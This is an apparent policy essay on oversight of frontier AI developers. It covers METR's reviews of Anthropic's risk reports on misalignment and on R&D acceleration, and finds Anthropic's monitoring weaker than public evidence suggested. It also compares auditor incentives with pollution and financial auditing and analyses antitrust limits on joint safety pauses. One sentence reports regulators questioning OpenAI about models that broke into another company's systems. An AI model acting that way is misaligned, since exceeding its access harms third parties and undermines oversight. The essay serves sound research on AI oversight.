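METR's reviews of Anthropic are the best public record of what a voluntary reviewer can find. METR (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and cited a survey of how its staff used them. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence either way. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

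A reviewer can find factual errors and weak arguments by reading a company's documents, but it is much harder to find what the company has left out of them.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's next report, from August. This time the subject was misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists eight claims that support a low estimate of the risk. Most of them give one of three kinds of reason:

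- The models probably lack strong abilities that they could use covertly.
- They are probably not severely misaligned.
- If they are, the company's monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent a catastrophe.

The METR reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Their agreement therefore provides little reassurance about later models, which may be more capable, because the reviewers had less faith in the training and safeguards.

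The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. It wasn't an audit at any of the four levels, since even AAL-1 includes testing a system. Still, the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring, one of its main defences, was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

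Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. Anthropic deserves credit for that, but this is evidence from only one critical review, and another developer might use the same right.

### What changed when METR moved in

Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic announced much better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR staff receive access similar to an employee's and work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact some sensitive information.

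METR published its first results under this kind of access on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public version of the risk report had been more reassuring. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote there that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

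The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two, so a compliance auditor looking for false statements would probably have passed it. Readers learned how close the number was to two only because an outsider had seen the private figures and was free to judge whether the public wording was a fair summary.

Readers still couldn't check METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Someone who worries that AI is speeding up AI research shouldn't want a developer to publish how. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep the same details from competitors, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. METR was able to publish its main conclusions and state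 whether they depended on redacted evidence, so readers at least know which conclusions they are taking on trust.

A law could require the full evidence to go to an official who has no commercial interest in it. The FRONTIER Act would do this with IVO reports, but the Illinois law doesn't do it with audits. Anthropic has probably given METR more access than Illinois would require it to give an auditor, who is entitled only to what is reasonably necessary for a yearly compliance check. A legal requirement would matter more for developers that would never give METR access voluntarily.

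### The conditions for working inside a company

Evelyn Aswad, a law professor, is unsure whether any of this will be enough. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, calls the questions "inconvenient" and asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. One way to answer is to compare the arrangement with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets five conditions:

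1. The evaluator is independent. The company doesn't own or govern it, has no other significant business with it and doesn't make its pay depend on the findings.
2. The company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them disagree with each other and with its staff in public.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access after a time-limited redaction process, and can speak directly to the board.
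4. The company can't retaliate against unwelcome findings, and the evaluator's funding will survive them.
5. Evaluators can see what the company's own highly privileged employees can see, apart from sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

Some of the signatories work for organisations that would carry out the evaluations, including METR and SecureBio, a non-profit specialising in biological risks. They have an interest in terms that favour evaluators, although most of these conditions would also make an honest evaluator's work easier to trust.

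Anthropic comes fairly close to meeting the fifth condition in METR's case. It is making progress on the second, because it also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture and has begun talks with others, including Hugging Face. The letter's third condition allows a company to make redactions that protect critical interests in intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions in November may well have met that condition, even though they removed most of the best evidence. If so, the condition is too weak. It could require the company to show the redacted passages to at least one outsider who can object.

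Accenture is a harder case under the first condition. Anthropic pays it for the evaluation, and in December 2025 the two companies announced a business partnership in which Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. A firm that makes money by installing Claude for its customers has a reason not to find Claude dangerous. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, but a partnership can create the same conflict.

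A voluntary arrangement is least able to satisfy the fourth condition. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), a critic of the plan, argues that METR has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic gave up its veto, and METR's critical findings since then suggest that these ties haven't kept it from reporting problems. But Gyges is still right that METR's authority is revocable, because Anthropic could end METR's access without breaking any law, whereas a bank can't send a government examiner away.

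METR says that its need for good relations with the companies shaped the February pilot. A company could leave without METR telling the public, METR set itself a high bar for contesting redactions, and it refrained from making some unflattering claims. METR's account is direct evidence of pressure that critics usually have to infer.

### Why the choice of auditor matters more than the payment

The pressure is easier to see in a small model. Suppose an auditor has found something bad and can either report it or soften it. Reporting it raises the chance that the developer will hire someone else by *d*, and the auditor would lose future fees worth *F*. If the auditor softens the finding, somebody discovers this with probability *q*, and the auditor loses reputation and other business worth *R*. For an auditor that cares only about money, honesty pays when

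*qR* > *dF*.

An auditor that charges $1 million a year for an AAL-2 audit and expects five more years of work has future fees, *F*, of $5 million. If an unfavourable report raises the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, honesty costs the auditor an expected $2 million. If the discovery of a dishonest report would lose it $10 million of other business, the auditor will be honest only if the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent. For a judgement about a rare catastrophe, that chance is probably far lower.

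Anthropic accepts that its payments are a problem. Stanciuc reports that when the company announced the Accenture arrangement, it said pooled or government funding would be better. But if a common fund pays the auditor and the developer still chooses the auditor, *d* and *F* stay the same and so does the temptation. Central payment works only if somebody other than the developer also chooses the auditor. Then *d* falls to zero, and even a small chance of discovery is enough.

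The model also applies to non-profits, with access in place of fees. METR may not need a developer's money, but it can't study frontier models from the inside without a developer's permission. A legal right of access would remove that dependence, which no change in funding would do.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on these incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state had long required heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In the experiment reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for some plants and not others.

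The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in the regulator's new system, which assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers revisited some plants to repeat the emissions measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59 per cent actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, which is where an auditor would put an invented number. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction compared with the differences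 between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, presumably because they now expected the regulator to find out.

Gujarat's old system required audits but let the audited companies choose their auditors, as Illinois's law will, and the legal requirement alone didn't make the audits honest. The same kind of auditor reported much more truthfully when the incentives changed.

The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI. An engineer can measure a chimney again and get nearly the same number, but no instrument measures whether a model's safeguards are adequate. Repeat checks would work well for narrower claims, such as a score on a fixed set of questions or whether the tested model is the one on sale. Gujarat also had many qualified auditors. With three qualified firms and six developers, a lottery adds little randomness, and it may assign biology specialists to a company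 whose main problem is hacking. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't fully separate the effect of random assignment from that of repeat measurements. Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors often made numbers up. An AI evaluator under pressure is more likely to omit a doubt or accept a narrow scope, which is harder to catch.

### Financial auditing after Enron

The American energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services, so it risked losing more than the audit fee if it audited Enron strictly.

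Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which kept private auditors and company payment but changed much around them:

- Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.
- An independent committee of the board hires and supervises the auditor, so the managers who prepared the accounts don't.
- The partner in charge must hand over to another after five years.
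- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body under the SEC's supervision, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and can fine auditors or bar them from the work.

PCAOB inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the accounts or the company's controls. This doesn't mean that nearly half of all company accounts are wrong, because inspectors choose many of these audits for their risk and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. But it does show that poor audits remain common two decades after the reform, and that an overseer can detect them without waiting for a company to collapse. The new rules also didn't prevent the unexpected failures of 2008, such as that of the bank Lehman Brothers, which received a clean opinion on its 2007 accounts and went bankrupt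 in September 2008.

Of the rules for financial auditors, the ban on consulting for audit clients is the easiest to apply to AI, because enforcing it takes no knowledge of AI. A legislature could forbid anyone who sells a developer's products, or who helped to design its safeguards, from auditing that developer. The White House accord borrowed the board committee from financial auditing but left out the overseer, which is mainly what keeps auditors honest. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, may request an outside review of the August risk report without the managers' approval. It hadn't done so, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026).

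The PCAOB can judge an audit because accountants have agreed rules on what counts as revenue or debt, and it draws its inspectors from a profession with many thousands of members. AI has no comparable rules, and an AI overseer would have to recruit from the same small group as the auditors and the developers.

### An overseer, central assignment or compulsory insurance

Brundage and colleagues recommend a body like the PCAOB for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. At AAL-3, they would also have an oversight body read the unredacted reports and inspect the audits, and they would require someone other than the company to pay the auditor. In the model, an overseer raises *q*. The overseer could start with a few experts who repeat the most important test from a sample of audits each year. It needs a legal basis, though, because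 otherwise a developer could refuse to have its auditor checked.

Central assignment lowers *d*. A lottery among three firms makes little sense, but an official could choose from firms with the right expertise for each developer and appoint one for a fixed term, say three years, that the developer couldn't end early. That would keep most of the benefit of the Gujarat design and let the auditor get to know the company. It would also let the official send a hostile auditor to a company the government dislikes, so the reasons for each appointment should be public. The companies could set up a similar scheme among themselves without a law, but each would have to accept an auditor it hadn't chosen and trust the others not to leave the first time they received a bad one.

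*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, argues that IVOs will have a financial reason to be lenient if developers select and pay them. It proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance instead, so that insurers would assess the risk with their own capital at stake. An insurer that approves a dangerous model may have to pay the victims, whereas an IVO that does so loses at most its licence and its business.

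The size of the policy limits this incentive. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage and must carry $1 billion of insurance. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year, while the total expected harm is $1 billion a year. If an audit would lead to changes that halve the risk, it saves the insurer $5 million a year. That would pay for several AAL-2 audits at present prices, so even a capped policy could lead to serious checks. But the insurer wouldn't insist on a two-month delay that cost the developer $100 million, even though the delay would save the public $500 million in expected harm.

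Insurers also have to be willing to sell the cover. Some have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those requests quickly. If no insurer will cover a catastrophe, compulsory insurance amounts to banning frontier models without a vote. The United States faced a similar difficulty with nuclear power. Each plant must carry $500 million of private liability insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator has to contribute to a common fund of more than $10 billion. A similar fund for AI would make developers pay for each other's accidents, which would give each of them a reason to want its rivals strictly audited.

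## How this differs from competition policy

Competition policy is the law and enforcement that deals with monopoly abuse, harmful mergers and agreements between rivals. It aims to make companies win customers by offering lower prices or better products, and it applies to AI companies as it does to airlines or cement makers. A common insurance fund would bring rival developers together to discuss what each must do, and competition authorities distrust such meetings.

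### What competition authorities look for

A company has market power if it can raise its prices or let its product get worse without losing enough customers to make this unprofitable. This is usually legal, but competition authorities ask whether a company has abused its power, for instance by shutting rivals out. They also ask whether a merger or partnership would reduce rivalry. When a cloud company invests billions in an AI developer, an authority will ask whether the two would otherwise have competed. Finally, authorities look for collusion, such as a secret agreement between developers on what to charge.

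In a current European abuse case, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's business service, which kept other companies' AI assistants off the platform and left users with only Meta's own. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta then offered to let rivals in for a fee, which the European Commission thought too high for them to sustain. In June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore access while it investigates. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejects Meta's argument that technical pressures justified the exclusion, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

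The dispute is about access to WhatsApp's users, not the safety of the assistants. Meta says the order helps OpenAI. Four months later, the Commission's AI Office was questioning OpenAI about models that had broken into another company's systems. The two actions are consistent because regulators can protect OpenAI as a competitor while also protecting the public from its mistakes.

### Two kinds of size

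| | Competition policy | Safety rules for large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | High prices, poor products and little choice for customers | Deaths or enormous damage, mostly among people who aren't customers |
| **Measure of size** | Market share, number of users, turnover | Training compute, often combined with revenue or spending |
| **Typical remedy** | Fines, access for rivals, a blocked merger, a break-up | Tests, audits, incident reports, a stopped release |
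| **Enforcer in the US** | Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, private plaintiffs | State attorneys general |
| **Enforcer in the EU** | The Commission's competition department and national authorities | The Commission's AI Office |

The EU's Digital Markets Act shows how competition policy measures size. It places extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. The Act presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it meets both a financial test and a platform test. The company must have had at least €7.5 billion of turnover in the EU in each of the past three years, or be worth at least €75 billion. It must also run a platform, such as a search engine or messaging service, with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. Neither test depends on how much computing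 the company used to train a model.

Two invented companies show how much the measures can differ. Pellworth sells software that writes up doctors' notes. Its model took only 10^22 operations to train, but 85 per cent of the hospitals that buy such software use Pellworth's, and the company earns $900 million a year. Its contracts forbid hospitals from trying rival products, and it is about to buy its only serious competitor. Tarnbeck has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It spends $1.2 billion of investors' money a year on research, but has only 40 customers and $30 million of revenue.

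| | Pellworth | Tarnbeck |
|---|---|---|
| **Could a competition authority act?** | Yes, against the contracts and the purchase | No, it has no market power |
| **Does it have the EU AI Act's heavier duties?** | No | Yes, if it sells the model in the EU |
| **Must it have an audit in Illinois from 2028?** | No, its model took too little compute | No, its revenue is too low |
| **Would Anthropic's June 2026 proposal cover it?** | No | Yes, because of its research spending |

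The two fields differ clearly in the first two rows, but Illinois covers neither company. A revenue test misses developers that spend heavily and sell little, such as Tarnbeck.

### What an audit costs a small company

Safety rules can still affect competition. An audit costs roughly the same however many customers the developer has, so it takes a smaller share of revenue as the company grows. A $5 million annual audit takes 1 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $500 million and 0.01 per cent at one with $50 billion. If both companies keep a tenth of their revenue as profit, the audit costs the smaller one 10 per cent of its profit and the larger one 0.1 per cent. Economists use the term "barrier to entry" for a cost that newcomers must bear and that makes it harder for them to challenge established companies.

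The $5 million is probably high for the fee alone. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay about 0.1 per cent of it for an AAL-1 audit and at least 0.2 per cent for an AAL-2 audit. But these fees exclude the costs of staff time and delay. If those brought the total to $20 million, the audit would take 4 per cent of revenue, which a company with thin profits would notice.

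Exempting smaller companies removes most of this burden, but it makes the cost jump at the threshold. In Illinois, a developer pays nothing until its revenue passes $500 million, and then it pays for the whole audit. At a profit margin of 10 per cent, it would need another $50 million of sales to earn back a $5 million audit, so it has a reason to stay just below the threshold. That reason is weak for a fast-growing company. If its revenue doubles every year, it will go from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks.

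The audit also costs little compared with the other expenses of entering this business. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, not counting the failed experiments that precede it. A newcomer that can raise this much is unlikely to be deterred by a $5 million audit.

### Whether rules entrench the leaders

The charge of regulatory capture is that the leading developers want regulation because it would keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, made this charge in September 2026, after Amodei had called for both regulation and permission to coordinate with rivals. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," Ferguson said, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). He was giving his personal opinion and named no company. The administration later described the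 companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The subtitle of the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* calls Amodei's fears convenient because they crush his competition.

Amodei answers, according to Fortune (2026), that the rules he favours exempt companies below certain levels of revenue or spending. Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden. Their objection has some merit, because an exempt company may still have to pay a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt, and its investors will take account of the costs it would face if it grew enough to lose the exemption. A large customer may also ask every supplier for the audit report that the law requires only from the biggest.

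Barriers to entry would be higher under voluntary audit than under regulation. A statute can exempt small developers, but no statute governs what a bank asks of its suppliers. If customers came to expect audits, as supporters of the voluntary approach hope, a start-up would have to buy one or lose the sale. Both approaches can therefore make entry harder, but a legal duty at least lets a legislature decide how large a developer must be before the duty applies.

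Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable if the companies are asking for a rule that slows every developer equally, because whoever is ahead today would then stay ahead for longer. It is much less reasonable if the limit applies only to models more capable than any before them, since that restricts the leader most and lets the followers catch up while the leader waits. It is also much less reasonable for an audit that only large developers need, which gives them little protection against newcomers because they are the ones who pay for it.

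### When cooperation on safety looks like collusion

Competition law is a more direct obstacle when developers try to agree on safety measures among themselves. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are one of these kinds, and Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause in AI development has exactly that form.

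Even under the rule of reason, safety may not be a defence. An association of American engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy" of the Sherman Act. Congress had decided that competition was good for customers, and the engineers couldn't ask a court to decide otherwise for their own profession. A judge might be more sympathetic to AI developers because the potential harm is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but Felstead doubts that a company's lawyers would want to spend years finding out.

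The risk depends on how the companies arrange a pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer should stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers should then stop work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead compares three versions of the plan:

- **Each company decides for itself.** This raises little concern, since there is no agreement. It also achieves little, because a company that stops alone loses ground.
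- **Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor.** The auditor runs the tests and tells the companies when to stop. This is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still keeps another company's product off the market.
- **The companies promise each other to stop.** A court could find this illegal per se.

Firm commitments, compliance checks and penalties for leaving would make a pause more likely to hold, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

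External audits are usually much less likely to break competition law. If six developers each hire an auditor, none of them has agreed to sell less. They could probably also agree on a common test for biological dangers, since competitors in many industries set technical standards together. They would be in legal trouble if they used the same meeting to fix the fee they all pay auditors, or to agree that nobody would release a new model before spring.

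### The subscribers' lawsuit

Within a week of Amodei's call to slow down, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX's AI business and Google. They filed the suit on 18 September 2026 in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of all the companies' paying American subscribers. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all publicly supported the proposals in Amodei's essay on 12 September, the day he published it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work.

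Public support for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement unless the companies also settled who would slow down, by how much and for how long. But even a weak case can worry a company, because a successful antitrust plaintiff recovers three times the loss. Suppose 30 million subscribers each pay $240 a year, and a court finds that a slowdown reduced the value of what they bought by 5 per cent. The loss would be $360 million a year, and the companies would owe about $1.1 billion for each year of it.

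The plaintiffs object to competitors privately agreeing to slow down, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to the companies asking the government for regulation, or even for an exemption from antitrust law. Their position is therefore less hostile to safety rules than it first appears. One of their arguments is that self-interested companies shouldn't control AI safety by agreement among themselves.

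### Whether developers need a waiver

Amodei anticipated the problem in his essay, writing that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support" and asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. Within days OpenAI said it was already working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

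The two executives can both be right, because they may have had different activities in mind. Developers can compare testing methods without a waiver, but a joint limit on the pace of development is close to the agreements that courts condemn outright. Like Altman, Miller takes the view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

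There is still some evidence that legal uncertainty discourages cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only ones already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a sign that antitrust concerns may keep developers from testing each other's unreleased models, where a discovery would be most useful. But the two companies might equally have wanted to protect their trade secrets, so this is weak evidence. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, has asked the authorities for clear "safe harbors" for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity, meaning a list of activities that the authorities promise not to challenge.

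Congress is unlikely to grant a broad antitrust exemption. Senator Hawley, who supports mandatory testing, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Earlier in the year, before the argument became so public, senators had sought a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

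Most antitrust experts seem to agree with Hawley about the exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of them how the law should treat competitors that agree to slow down for safety. Most rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that suppress competition. Another preferred guidance because officials can change it more easily than Congress can change a statute. A third thought the best policy was for the government to regulate AI in advance, since the major developers had shown that they lacked the incentive to prevent the dangers themselves. The Chamber doesn't give the number of answers or name the experts, so its survey is better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

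Guidance can take the form of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. The department and the FTC have also been rewriting their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). A letter or new guidelines would reassure developers about federal enforcement but would not bind a state attorney general or a group of subscribers, so guidance alone would not have prevented the September lawsuit.

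### Why a legal duty is safer than a pledge

If Congress required every frontier developer to stop work on a model that failed a specified test, six developers might stop on the same day, as they would under a joint pledge. But each would be obeying the law, without having promised the others anything. Felstead concludes that the antitrust problem would "largely fall away", because obeying a binding legal duty isn't a conspiracy.

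Government approval protects companies from antitrust liability much less than a legal duty does. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse a price-fixing scheme by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. If the signatories of the White House accord agreed at their regular meetings to delay their products, the president's signature would be a poor defence, because it doesn't change the Sherman Act.

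A law also gives less protection from antitrust liability if it lets the industry make the decisions. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which ordered cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the board could be liable under antitrust law because the state didn't actively supervise it. A state that created an AI standards body run by developers would need officials who could review and overturn its decisions. Proposals for a federal body supervised by a government agency address much the same concern.

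These differences matter most for the strongest safety measures. A company can pledge to have an audit without much legal risk, so competition law hardly affects the choice between voluntary and mandatory audits. A pledge to delay a dangerous model if competitors do the same carries far more legal risk, yet a company in a race needs this pledge most from its rivals. If such delays are necessary, the safest way to get them is to require them by statute.

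### What neither field can do for the other

A market can be very competitive and still unsafe. If ten developers have equal shares and low prices, a competition authority has little to object to, yet all ten may be skipping the same safety test to avoid falling behind. Breaking up a dominant developer could reduce safety by adding another company to the race, or improve it if the dominant company had grown careless because customers had nowhere else to go. A competition authority isn't equipped to tell which would happen, and one of the Chamber's experts argued that weighing safety against competition is beyond the authorities' remit and expertise.

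A good audit also does nothing about market power. An auditor could find Pellworth's software accurate and secure, and hospitals would still pay too much for it because their contracts forbid them to try anything else. A safety order can also reduce competition. If only two developers sell a certain kind of model and a regulator withdraws one developer's model, the other developer has a monopoly until that model returns, and a competition authority may have to monitor the remaining developer's prices.

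The United States has long separated safety regulation from competition policy in air travel. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft regardless of how many airlines compete on the route. In January 2024 a federal judge blocked JetBlue's purchase of Spirit Airlines at the Justice Department's request because travellers who relied on Spirit's low fares would have lost them, not because of the condition of either airline's planes.
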